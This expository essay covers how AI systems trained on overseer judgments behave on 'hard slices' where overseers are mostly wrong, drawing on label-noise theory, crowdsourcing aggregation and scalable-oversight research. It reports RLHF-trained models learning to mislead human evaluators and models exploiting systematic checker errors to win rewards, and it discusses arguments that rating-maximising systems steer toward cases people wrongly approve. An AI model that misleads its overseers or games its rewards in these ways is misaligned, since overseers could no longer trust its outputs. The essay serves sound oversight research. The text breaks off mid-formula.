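# Learning correct behavior on tasks where overseers are usually wrong

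## When the overseer is wrong more often than right

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants partly on human judgments. People mark answers as right or wrong, or choose the better of two answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its behavior fits those judgments. Whoever supplies the judgments is called the overseer, which may be a person, a group, or a weaker AI model. All overseers make mistakes, but this usually does little harm because their correct judgments outnumber the mistakes. On some recognizable kinds of case, however, such as graduate-level science questions or programs with subtle bugs, an overseer may be wrong more often than right. A set of such cases is called a hard slice. Since most of the overseer's judgments on a hard slice are wrong, it is not obvious that a system can learn to answer correctly there.

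### How judgments become behavior

In supervised learning, the simplest method, a developer collects labeled examples, such as a program with a reviewer's verdict that it has no bug. A training algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers so that the model gives those labels a higher probability. The labels are the algorithm's only evidence about what is right. If 70% of the labels on some kind of program are wrong, a model that fits the labels as well as possible will put 70% of its probability on the wrong verdict, and it will choose that verdict when it has to pick one.

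Chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps OpenAI used for a model that criticises code. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, and paid contractors rate them. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Then they optimise the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is popular because judging an answer usually takes less time than writing a good one.

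*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an output's correctness, human approval of it and its reward model score can diverge. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and they could see the model's argument for one of the answers. RLHF raised the rate at which evaluators approved of the model's answers but barely changed how often the answers were correct. With a reward model built from ordinary chatbot users' preferences, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for the task, their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Evaluators of computer programs, who had ten minutes and could run tests, accepted 47.9% of wrong programs after RLHF, up from 29.6%. The models were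 small and the evaluators were hurried, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to other settings. But the results show that optimising for approval can produce tasks on which overseers are usually wrong, even if they weren't before training.

### A thousand code reviews

Suppose an overseer answers 1,000 yes/no questions asking "does this program have a bug?" Of these, 900 are routine, and the overseer gets 95% of them right. The other 100 involve misleading code, either real bugs that seem harmless or odd-looking lines that are in fact fine, and the overseer gets 30% of them right. That makes 855 + 30 = 885 correct labels, an accuracy of 88.5%. Most developers would be content with that accuracy, but they couldn't tell from it that the labels are usually wrong on 100 of the questions.

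Training on those labels might produce either of two systems. One is always right and agrees with the overseer on 885 questions. The other is right on every routine question and wrong on every subtle one, and it agrees with the overseer on 925 questions, 855 routine and 70 subtle. So the worse system scores higher on the training labels. A developer who tested both systems on fresh labels from the same overseer would also choose the worse one.

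Scattered errors don't have this effect. If the same 115 errors are spread evenly over all 1,000 questions, so that every question has an 11.5% chance of a wrong label, the always-right system still matches 88.5% of the labels. But any system that answers some kind of question incorrectly can now expect to match fewer, so the incentive favors correct answers even though the labels' overall accuracy hasn't changed.

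Real errors bunch up like this in at least one large collection, where the tasks that seem hard and the tasks that are badly graded are largely the same. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a set of software problems on which automated tests, rather than people, decide whether a fix counts. In the original task pool, the audit found tests liable to reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a model never solved, against 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Human labels gave a similar split, 61% against 21%. Part of this overlap arises because a faulty test can make an ordinary task look impossible. When the researchers wrote the missing requirement into the task, the model passed about two more of its eight attempts on average.

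### Two readings of "30% correct"

The figure of 30% for the subtle-bug questions could describe two quite different overseers.

On the variable reading, each of the 100 subtle questions has a 30% chance of a correct answer every time somebody reviews it. On the fixed reading, reviewers always get the same 30 questions right and the other 70 wrong. The two cases look the same after one round of labels but differ after a second. Two independent reviewers would disagree on about 42% of the subtle questions under the variable reading (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) and on none of them under the fixed reading. If slips on the routine questions are independent, reviewers disagree there about 9.5% of the time. A developer who uses disagreement as a warning sign would therefore find the subtle questions easily in the variable case, but in the fixed case they would look like the most reliable part of the data.

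Adding reviewers doesn't help under either reading. If eleven independent reviewers judge each subtle question and the majority decides, the number of correct verdicts stays at 30 under the fixed reading but falls to about 8 under the variable reading, because a majority vote makes the more likely answer even more likely.

What both versions have in common is systematic error: error that recurs on cases of the same kind, so that repetition does not average it away. Random error does average away. A model of human labelling by Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, makes the difference exact. The chance that annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ is

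$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(\mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt})$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, $\mu_j$ stands for the true label, $\beta_j$ for the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ for the annotator's lasting habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for passing states such as tiredness. Asking the same person again averages out $\sigma$. Asking different people averages out $\rho$, at least where their habits differ. Neither touches $\beta$, and if $\beta_j$ is negative enough, a typical annotator will be wrong on that item more often than right.

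Chew and colleagues fitted the model to data in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Error varied much more between items than between annotators or between occasions (standard deviations of 0.74, 0.30 and 0.22 on the model's scale). However, they counted a label as an error when it differed from the annotators' consensus. An item on which all the annotators made the same mistake would therefore have counted as free of error, so a study of this design cannot detect the fixed reading.

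The typical case is probably somewhere between the two readings. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. A second contractor working alone found serious problems in only 6% of them. When a critic model had flagged a problem and the contractor could read the criticism, the figure was 24%. That figure covers only flagged answers, and critic models sometimes report bugs that don't exist. Still, a second reviewer from the same pool seems to miss much of what the first one missed.

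### Usually wrong, but not always outvoted

On a yes/no question, an overseer who is usually wrong favors the wrong answer, since there is only one. With more options, the right answer can still be the plurality answer, meaning the one people give most often, even if most people are wrong. If a question has $k$ options, the right answer can be the plurality answer with any share of the votes above $1/k$, but it is guaranteed to be only if its share is more than half. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves a general version of this guarantee; when a question has a single right answer, a plurality vote can fail only if at least half the votes are wrong. Both thresholds are 50% for two options. With four options, if the right answer gets between 25% and 50% of the votes, whether it is the plurality answer depends on how the wrong votes are split among the other three.

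The best-known human scores on hard questions fall in that gap. Domain experts wrote GPQA, a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Blind guessing would score 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question on average, and experts in the field scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes recognised in hindsight.

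So the non-experts were wrong about two times in three, but the right answer may still have been the most common one. Suppose that on every question 12% of non-experts know the answer and the rest guess evenly among the four options. Then the right answer gets 34% of the votes and each wrong one gets 22%, so a large enough crowd would pick the right answer every time. Suppose instead that each question has one tempting wrong option that draws 46% of the votes, while the other two wrong options get 10% each. The non-experts' score is still 34%, but a large enough crowd would be wrong every time. GPQA collected only three non-expert answers per question, too few to tell which pattern holds on any given question. The 34% is also an average over questions, so it can be read in the same two ways as the 30% in the code-review example.

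### Why the problem is a current one

In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike argued that humans were "not actually weak supervisors" because people who read a chatbot's responses could usually tell whether they were any good. That may well still be true for everyday chat, but models have since surpassed people on expert questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts could answer and most non-experts got wrong. (The page also quotes 65% for experts, but that figure is for the wider set, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.) That score leaves hardly any room for improvement, because experts who rechecked Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on oversight, marked seven questions as unreliable, leaving 191 sound ones,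 or 96.5%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

A skilled non-expert who grades such a model's chemistry answers is therefore in much the same position as the overseer of the subtle-bug questions. Researchers can reproduce the gap with two AI models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) picked expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weaker models, meant to act as judges, scored between 11% and 26% when they answered these questions alone.

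Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect the worst trouble in safety research itself, which developers hope to hand over to AI agents. Much of this research consists of tasks for which "human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding how much a set of experiments says about a future model. Training for human approval will tend to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. Physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether, but developers may not get the chance to correct an overconfident safety assessment before they act on it. This is a prediction based on argument rather than measurement, though the results of Wen and colleagues are consistent with it.

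### What a developer might know

A developer may know which cases are hard, that the overseer's labels on them are mostly wrong, or what the right answers are. It's possible to know each of these without knowing the next, though people often talk as if they came together, and some are much more useful than others.

A developer who knows only which 100 questions are subtle can set them aside and train on the other 900, but can't tell whether to trust the labels on the 100. Many hard questions have labels that are right 60% of the time, and those are worth keeping. Knowing that the labels are mostly wrong is much more useful, at least for yes/no questions, because the developer can reverse them. Reversal raises the number of correct labels among the 100 from 30 to 70, and the total from 885 to 925. Under the variable reading, reversing the majority verdict of eleven reviewers gets about 92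 of the 100 right. Under the fixed reading, 70 is the limit, because reversal makes the 30 correct labels wrong. Reversal doesn't work for questions with four options, because ruling out a wrong label still leaves three possible answers.

The right answers have to come from trusted labels, which somebody knows to be correct without relying on the ordinary overseer. The usual ways to get them, according to Leike, are to run the code and see what happens or to pay someone more expert. Both eventually stop working, because no better expert is available to hire and nobody wants to test some outcomes by letting them happen. A cheaper method is to plant a flaw in an answer on purpose. The developer then knows that the altered version is very likely worse than the original, even without knowing how good the original was. However, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

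Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge a developer needs, and they hold five main views. Theorists who study learning with noisy labels hold that when the labels favor a wrong answer, no method that relies on the labels alone can find the right one. Crowdsourcing researchers are more hopeful, and hold that many judgments, combined with the pattern of who agrees with whom, can reveal an answer that most of the judges missed. A third group thinks that a capable model may already have learned the right answer, and that even faulty labels from a weaker supervisor can be enough to draw it out. A fourth would leave the hard cases unlabelled, and either train on easy cases with good labels or rely on what the model has already learned about what is true. A fifth would improve the overseer, for example by having two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the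 hope that a judge who starts out wrong will end up right.

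## The view that labels alone cannot teach the right answer

Statisticians have studied learning from faulty labels since the 1980s, and many of their results are encouraging. Even when most labels are wrong, a learner can find the right answer to each question as long as it appears in the labels slightly more often than any one wrong answer. The same mathematics leads to the pessimistic view, because when a wrong answer is the most common, collecting more labels only makes the learner surer of it, and no way of processing them helps.

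### Errors that leave the ranking intact

The simplest model is random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988. Every yes/no label has the same chance $\eta$ of coming out reversed. Take a classifier, meaning any rule that assigns an answer to each case, and suppose it is wrong on a share $R$ of cases. It can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability $(1-\eta)R$, or the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which has probability $\eta(1-R)$. The total is

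$$\text{disagreement} = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that much of the theory rests on this formula. If $\eta$ is below one half, classifiers with fewer true errors also have fewer disagreements with the labels. A developer can therefore train on the labels as they are and pick the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them, which theorists call empirical risk minimization. Noisy labels require more data, because the number of labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Compared with clean labels, a noise rate of 10% multiplies that number by about 1.6, a rate of 40% by 25, and a rate of 49% by 2,500.

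When $\eta$ is above one half, the ranking reverses. At $\eta = 0.7$ the formula becomes $0.7 - 0.4R$, so a perfect classifier disagrees with 70% of the labels and one that is always wrong disagrees with only 30%. Someone who knew that $\eta$ was above one half could pick the classifier with the most disagreements. But nobody can tell this from the labels alone, because the data look the same whether the truth follows some rule and 30% of labels are wrong, or the truth follows the opposite rule and 70% are wrong.

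A constant error rate describes human reviewers poorly, because they find some programs harder than others. The encouraging result doesn't require a constant rate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that if the error rate varies from case to case but stays below one half everywhere, the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels also best predicts the correct ones.

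They also considered error rates that depend on the true answer, since reviewers may miss real bugs more often than they invent them. For programs of kind $x$, let $\rho_{\text{bug}}(x)$ be the chance that a reviewer passes a program with a bug, and $\rho_{\text{clean}}(x)$ the chance that a reviewer reports a bug in a clean one. If a share $p(x)$ of these programs really have a bug, the share that reviewers report as buggy is

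$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\rho_{\text{bug}}(x))\,p(x) + \rho_{\text{clean}}(x)\,(1-p(x))$$

Menon and colleagues assume that the two flip rates sum to less than one for every kind of case. When they sum to one, $p(x)$ drops out of the equation, and reviewers report the same number of bugs however many there are. When the sum is below one, a report of a bug is some evidence of a bug.

That is a weaker condition than being usually right. Reviewers who miss 70% of the bugs of some kind and wrongly flag 10% of clean programs satisfy it, since the rates sum to 0.8. Their reports are informative because they flag 30% of buggy programs and only 10% of clean ones. But their most common verdict is "no bug" for both buggy and clean programs, so a student that learns the most common verdict will miss every bug of that kind. For the subtle questions in the code-review example, both rates are 0.7 and sum to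 1.4, so a report of a bug is evidence that there isn't one.

### Relative signal strength and the two bounds

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, combine these conditions into a single number for each case. Relative signal strength measures how strongly the overseer's labels favor the right answer, compared with how strongly correct labels would. For yes/no questions it is

$$\text{RSS}(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12}{p(x)-\tfrac12},\ 0\right\}$$

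On a routine question from the example, where correct labels would be unanimous and the overseer is right 95% of the time, relative signal strength is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. On a subtle question, where the overseer is right 30% of the time, the fraction is −0.4, so relative signal strength is zero. It would also be zero if the overseer tossed a coin, so the measure doesn't distinguish useless labels from misleading ones.

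When a question has more than two options and a definite right answer, relative signal strength is the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer, or zero if it has no lead. It is 0.12 in the imaginary crowd that gave the right answer to a science question 34% of its votes and each wrong answer 22%. It is zero in the crowd with one tempting wrong answer, although the same share of that crowd voted correctly.

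Now let $\epsilon$ be the share of cases whose relative signal strength is at or below some small threshold $\kappa$. Zhu and colleagues call a classifier's errors beyond those of the best possible classifier its excess risk. They proved that for every learning method there is at least one problem of this description, with $K$ options and $n$ labels, on which the expected excess risk is at least

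$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac1n}\right)$$

and that plain training never does worse than

$$\epsilon + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right)$$

where $V$ measures how rich the available set of classifiers is. The symbols $\Omega$ and $\tilde O$ hide constants and logarithms. (The guarantee for plain training also requires that the set include the classifier that best fits the noisy labels.) More data shrinks the second term in each expression but leaves the first alone. If the weak-signal region is the 10% of questions that are subtle, then with two options the permanent part of the error is at least 5% for the best method and at most 10% for plain training, or 50 and 100 mistakes per 1,000 questions.

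To prove the lower bound, suppose a single case has probability $\epsilon$ and is always labeled "option 1". Let its true answer be drawn uniformly at random from the $K$ options. The training data are the same whichever answer is drawn, so any method gives the same response and is right with probability $1/K$, however many times the case appears in the data.

The remaining gap between the bounds, $\epsilon$ and $\frac{K-1}{K}\epsilon$, measures how much it helps to know where the labels are unreliable. In the proof, the learner can identify the suspect case and guess there. Plain training fits the labels everywhere, so it may be wrong on the whole region. Some cases below the threshold have a little signal, and enough data would eventually settle those, so the permanent loss comes from the cases where the signal is exactly zero.

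A small share of wrong labels can do harm when they are concentrated on one kind of case. A theorem of Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which Diochnos proves, shows that an adversary who corrupts only about 4.8% of the training examples can stop any learner from guaranteeing an error rate below 5%. The adversary targets one kind of case that makes up 5% of the data and corrupts examples until wrong labels there are as common as right ones. Reviewers aren't adversaries, but their mistakes concentrate on hard cases in much the same way.

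The milder condition, that the flip rates sum to less than one, is not enough for the learner to find the right answer unless it also knows the rates. Suppose that two thirds of the programs of some kind have a bug and reviewers miss a quarter of the bugs, or that only a third have a bug and reviewers wrongly flag a quarter of the clean ones. If reviewers make no other errors, they report a bug half the time in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from any number of reports whether "bug" or "no bug" is more likely to be right. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) uses a similar construction to show that the excess error of any method can be at least $\rho/16$, where $\rho$ is an upper limit on the sum of the flip rates. Adding other kinds of program whose answers are certain doesn't help, because reviewers' error rates on those programs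 may be different.

They also proved that plain training's excess error approaches at most $3\rho$, and concluded that plain training is optimal up to a constant factor. That constant is large. At $\rho = 0.5$ the lower bound is about 3% and the upper bound is 150%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. Their result shows that the excess error can't be eliminated, but it is of little use for predicting how large that error will be. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues are much better for that, since their permanent terms differ by at most a factor of two.

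### Copying, guessing and reversing

On the 100 subtle questions, a student could learn the label that reviewers give most often, ignore the labels and guess, or learn the opposite of the most common label. The number of right answers depends on which of the two readings of "30% correct" is true.

| What the student learns | Each review is right 30% of the time | The same 30 are always right |
|---|---|---|
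| The most common label | 0 | 30 |
| Nothing (it guesses) | 50 | 50 |
| The opposite of the most common label | 100 | 70 |

The overseer gets about 30 of the subtle questions right in either case. So when the errors vary from review to review, a student that learns from many reviews does worse on these questions than the overseer, just as a majority vote does. Averaging over reviews helps on the 900 routine questions, where the student gets all 900 right and the overseer gets 855. A developer with correct answers to the whole set would see overall accuracy improve from 88.5% to 90%, and would have to look at the subtle questions separately to notice that the student gets none of them right.

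The 30 in the last column applies if the student reproduces each label. If reviewers make their 70 mistakes because of a misleading cue, such as tidy formatting, the student might learn the cue and apply it to the other 30 questions. It could then end up close to zero here as well.

Guessing gives 50 errors and learning the common label gives up to 100, which is consistent with the two bounds. Reversing the common label seems to beat the lower bound, but it uses information that the bound doesn't allow. The proof gives the learner only the information that the labels on the slice may be worthless, which leaves open whether they are mostly wrong or perfectly good. If reviewers were right 60% of the time and their errors varied, learning the common label would get all 100 questions right and reversing it would get none. So a developer needs some evidence from outside the labels before reversing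 anything, and how hard that evidence is to get is a separate question.

### Why networks survive massive label noise

A well-known experiment seems to be evidence against this view. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognized more than 90% of test digits. The networks tolerated fewer random labels on photographs, which are harder to classify, but one still reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with ten random labels for every correct one.

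Rolnick and colleagues showed that networks can learn to recognize digits from twenty random labels for every correct one. With ten digits, a random label is right about one time in ten, so about 3 in every 21 labels were correct and 18 were wrong, with about 2 for each wrong digit. The right digit was still the most common label, so it is slightly misleading to say, as people often do, that the networks learned from twenty wrong labels for every right one. When the researchers made one wrong digit more common than the other wrong digits, accuracy barely changed until that digit was about as common as the right one.

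This is what the theory predicts. When errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the right answer is still the most common label as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ options, which is 50% for two options, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain deep networks reach the best possible accuracy up to that limit, given enough data. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy held up until the share of wrong labels reached 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, then fell sharply.

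The theory even predicts roughly how much more data is needed as noise increases. With $\alpha$ random labels per correct one, relative signal strength is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so it falls from 1/11 to 1/51 as $\alpha$ rises from 10 to 50. The number of labels needed should grow with the inverse square of signal strength, or by a factor of about 21. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels at $\alpha = 10$ and 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. Including the random labels, the totals are 22,000 and 510,000, a factor of 23.

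Human errors in labeling photographs also seem to leave the right answer as the most likely label for most images. Zhu and colleagues studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which 40% of the labels, all from human annotators, are wrong. They estimated that a wrong class is the most likely label for at most 4% of the images, and a simple classifier trained on these labels was right 95.7% of the time. The estimate comes from comparing two fitted classifiers, and they present it as a conjecture. It also concerns animals and vehicles, which most people recognize, so we shouldn't expect the same figure for graduate chemistry.

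Rolnick and colleagues let the chance of each error depend on the digit but not on the particular image, so their result on massive noise is no evidence that a network can learn the right answers on a hard slice. An experiment closer to the hard slice would label most of the badly written 7s as 1s and label the neat ones correctly. Even if the overall noise rate were tiny, the theory implies that a network with enough data would learn to label badly written 7s as 1s.

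### Errors regular enough to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that human mistakes are mostly of this harmful kind. The argument is item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will go badly. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes him as saying that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of what a rater will say therefore includes the rater's mistakes. A system that learns human feedback faithfully will learn those mistakes too, and if it then seeks the highest possible ratings, it will steer toward the cases where people wrongly approve.

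The lower bound shows only that the labels fail to identify the right answer, which leaves open whether a learner would find the wrong one. Yudkowsky adds that a regular error is easy to find. "Reviewers pass tidy code" is a short rule, and a system that discovers it will match more of the labels than one that is always right, as in the code-review example.

Reinforcement learning offers a way to test the argument, because an automatic checker's errors are easy to control. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker passes or fails each one, and training makes the passing answers more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that with random errors the outcome depends on the sign of

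$$J = 1 - (\text{share of right answers failed}) - (\text{share of wrong answers passed})$$

Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive, with the noise only slowing training, and take over if $J$ is negative. Training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards confirmed the switch at zero. Requiring $J$ to be positive is the same as requiring the flip rates to sum to less than one, but the setting is different, and here the condition is sufficient. A checker that passes 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has $J = 0.2$. Training would still favor right answers, because it compares the rewards of competing answers and doesn't need right answers to pass most of the time. But an overseer who approves 30% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has $J = -0.4$, so the theory predicts that training would move steadily toward the wrong answer.

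$J$ is an average over all wrong answers, and systematic errors can do harm even when that average looks good. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error, such as a format or a keyword, but can't learn to trigger a random one. In experiments for *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training collapsed when the checker always passed wrong answers containing the trigger "python". When the checker passed them 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was nearly normal. This is probably because at 100% the wrong answers earn as much reward as right ones and are easier to write, while at lower rates right answers earn more.

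So far this supports Yudkowsky, but those errors were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural errors in a popular set of short programming exercises, whose few tests accept some wrong programs every time. Zhang trained a small model on the original tests and an identical model on a much larger set of tests. About half of the reward that the original tests gave to suspect programs went to programs with real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the two models differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new exercises. The share of rewarded wrong programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the training was brief, so a stronger model might still learn to exploit gaps in the tests. The tests also gave the wrong programs they accepted the same reward as right ones,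 whereas on a hard slice the overseer prefers the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky's claim is in one respect more modest than the theorems. In the preface to *AGI Ruin*, he says only that people aren't on course to solve the listed problems in time, and he denies that any of them is impossible in principle. Item 20 also describes a system that learns and maximizes ratings perfectly. Real training doesn't produce such a system, and how close it comes is an empirical question.

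### What the learner already knows

The most important reply to the statistical case is that the theorems are correct but may not apply. The proof of the lower bound assumes that the true answer is drawn at random and that the learner's only information about it comes from the labels. Zhu and colleagues state that their limits hold only "without additional assumptions". A learner that has some other reason to favor the right answer can do better than one in $K$. Modern AI models may well be such learners, because they are trained on a great deal of code and chemistry before anyone trains them on an overseer's labels.

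Prior knowledge alone isn't enough, though. Suppose a model thinks there is an 80% chance that a program has a bug, and a reviewer labels it "no bug". If the model treats reviewers as 95% reliable, as they are on routine code, Bayes' rule lowers its estimate to 17%, so a single wrong label overturns a correct belief. If it thinks reviewers are right only half the time on this kind of code, the estimate stays at 80%. If it knows they are right only 30% of the time, the same label raises the estimate to 90%.

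## The view that many judgments together reveal the right answer

Given how often reviewers are right on each kind of code, a model could learn from their labels even where most of the labels are wrong. One reviewer's labels don't reveal that accuracy, but crowdsourcing researchers, who study how to combine answers from many paid online workers, think many reviewers' labels sometimes do, because reliable people tend to agree with one another. They also use people's guesses about how others will answer to help find the right answer. These methods can recover an answer that most of the crowd missed, but each needs an assumption about the crowd, and some of the assumptions fail on hard slices.

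### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

The case for asking more people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. His jury theorem of 1785 assumes that voters choose between two answers, err independently, and are each right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 60% accuracy, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98% of the time. If the probability is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as voters are added. With 40% accuracy, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 2% of the time.

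The voters don't have to be equally good. Shah and Yu (2018), in *Reducing Crowdsourcing to Graphon Estimation, Statistically*, give a bound that depends only on the average accuracy $\bar p$ of the $n$ people who answer a question. If $\bar p$ is above one half,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\tfrac{n}{2}(2\bar p-1)^2\right)$$

With an average of 60%, 231 voters bring the bound below 1%. By symmetry, with an average of 40% the same expression limits the chance that the majority is right. (With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the plurality answer.)

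### Learning whom to trust

A majority vote counts every worker equally, which wastes information if some workers are much better than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate how good each worker is without knowing any right answers. As Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, their model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the worker is to give each answer for each possible truth. One reviewer's table might contain a 60% chance of reporting a bug when there is one and a 5% chance when there isn't. The model's key assumption is that the workers' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed.

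Anyone who had the right answers could fill in these tables by counting, and anyone who had the tables could work out the right answers with Bayes' rule. A researcher usually has neither, and gets both by alternating between the two calculations, a procedure called expectation-maximization. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze a simple version for yes/no questions in which worker $i$ has a single accuracy $p_i$. Let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if worker $i$ answers yes to question $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_j$ be the current estimate of the probability that the right answer is yes. The starting values of $y_j$ might come from a majority vote. The researcher then estimates each worker's accuracy over the $m$ questions as the share of answers that match the current estimates:

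$$p_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left[X_{ij}\,y_j + (1-X_{ij})(1-y_j)\right]$$

Next come new estimates of the answers, which use those accuracies:

$$\frac{y_j}{1-y_j} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{2X_{ij}-1}$$

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. In effect, each vote from a worker with accuracy $p_i$ gets the weight $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. A worker with 90% accuracy outweighs five workers with 60% accuracy, a worker who tosses a coin has no weight, and a vote from a worker with 30% accuracy counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

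Combining many judgments can work very well even when most of the crowd knows nothing. Suppose 10 workers out of 400 always know the answer and the other 390 toss coins. A majority vote is right only about 69% of the time. But the ten always agree with each other and agree with each of the other workers only about half the time, so a method that compares workers' answers can identify them given enough questions. Gao and Zhou proved that when the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd size, majority voting in a large crowd is no better than guessing, while the error of the Dawid-Skene method still shrinks exponentially with the number of experts.

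### The same data with the answers reversed

As with a single reviewer's labels, the data can't rule out the opposite of the truth. If every answer in a solution is reversed and every accuracy $p_i$ is replaced with $1-p_i$, the new solution fits the data exactly as well. For example, two reviewers who are each right 30% of the time agree just as often as two who are each right 70% of the time. Agreement shows how far the reviewers' accuracies are from 50%, but not whether they are above or below it, and adding more reviewers or questions doesn't change that. For more than two options, Ibrahim and colleagues recover the confusion matrices only up to a relabeling of the options, and four options can be labeled in 24 ways.

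The choice between mirror images therefore has to rest on an assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2015) lists the usual ones: every worker is right at least half the time, the workers' average accuracy is at least one half, or one named worker is right at least half the time. Gao and Zhou use the second, so their procedure reverses all the answers if the estimated accuracies average below one half. On the 100 subtle questions from the code-review example, where reviewers are right 30% of the time, it would estimate their accuracy at 70% and return mostly wrong verdicts. The third assumption is the least demanding, since one person who beats chance on the subtle questions is enough, but the developer has to know who that person is.

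Adding the 900 routine questions raises the reviewers' average accuracy to 88.5%, so the assumption now holds, but the simple model still gets the subtle questions wrong. It gives each reviewer a single accuracy for all questions. If eleven reviewers are equally good, it weights them equally, which amounts to a majority vote. It also overestimates their accuracy, at about 93%, because on the subtle questions it mostly scores them against wrong verdicts. When a subtle question splits eight to three in favor of the wrong verdict, a typical result if errors vary from review to review, the model gives that verdict odds of roughly 300,000 to 1.

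### Workers who know different things

Gao and Zhou give an example, due to Nihar Shah, in which the method does worse than a plain majority vote. Half the workers are right 80% of the time on a common kind of question and guess on a rare kind, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose there are 100 workers and 10,000 questions, of which 100 are rare. Over the whole set, the common-question experts score 79.7% and the rare-question experts 50.3%, so the model gives the common-question experts more than a hundred times as much weight. On the rare questions it then relies on people who are guessing. Gao and Zhou prove that in such cases there is at least a 30% chance that the share of wrong answers is $\frac18 m^{-1/2}$ or more, where $m$ is the number of questions. That is about a dozen questions out of 10,000, and hiring more workers doesn't remove the problem. A majority vote does fine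 because the workers average 65% on both kinds of question.

Like the rare questions, the subtle bugs hardly affect anyone's estimated accuracy. Majority vote works in Shah's example because nobody there is worse than chance on anything, but on a hard slice it fails too.

An obvious repair is to let questions differ in difficulty. In one model that Shah and Yu describe, a worker of skill $w$ answers a question of difficulty $t$ correctly with probability

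$$w(1-t) + \tfrac12 t$$

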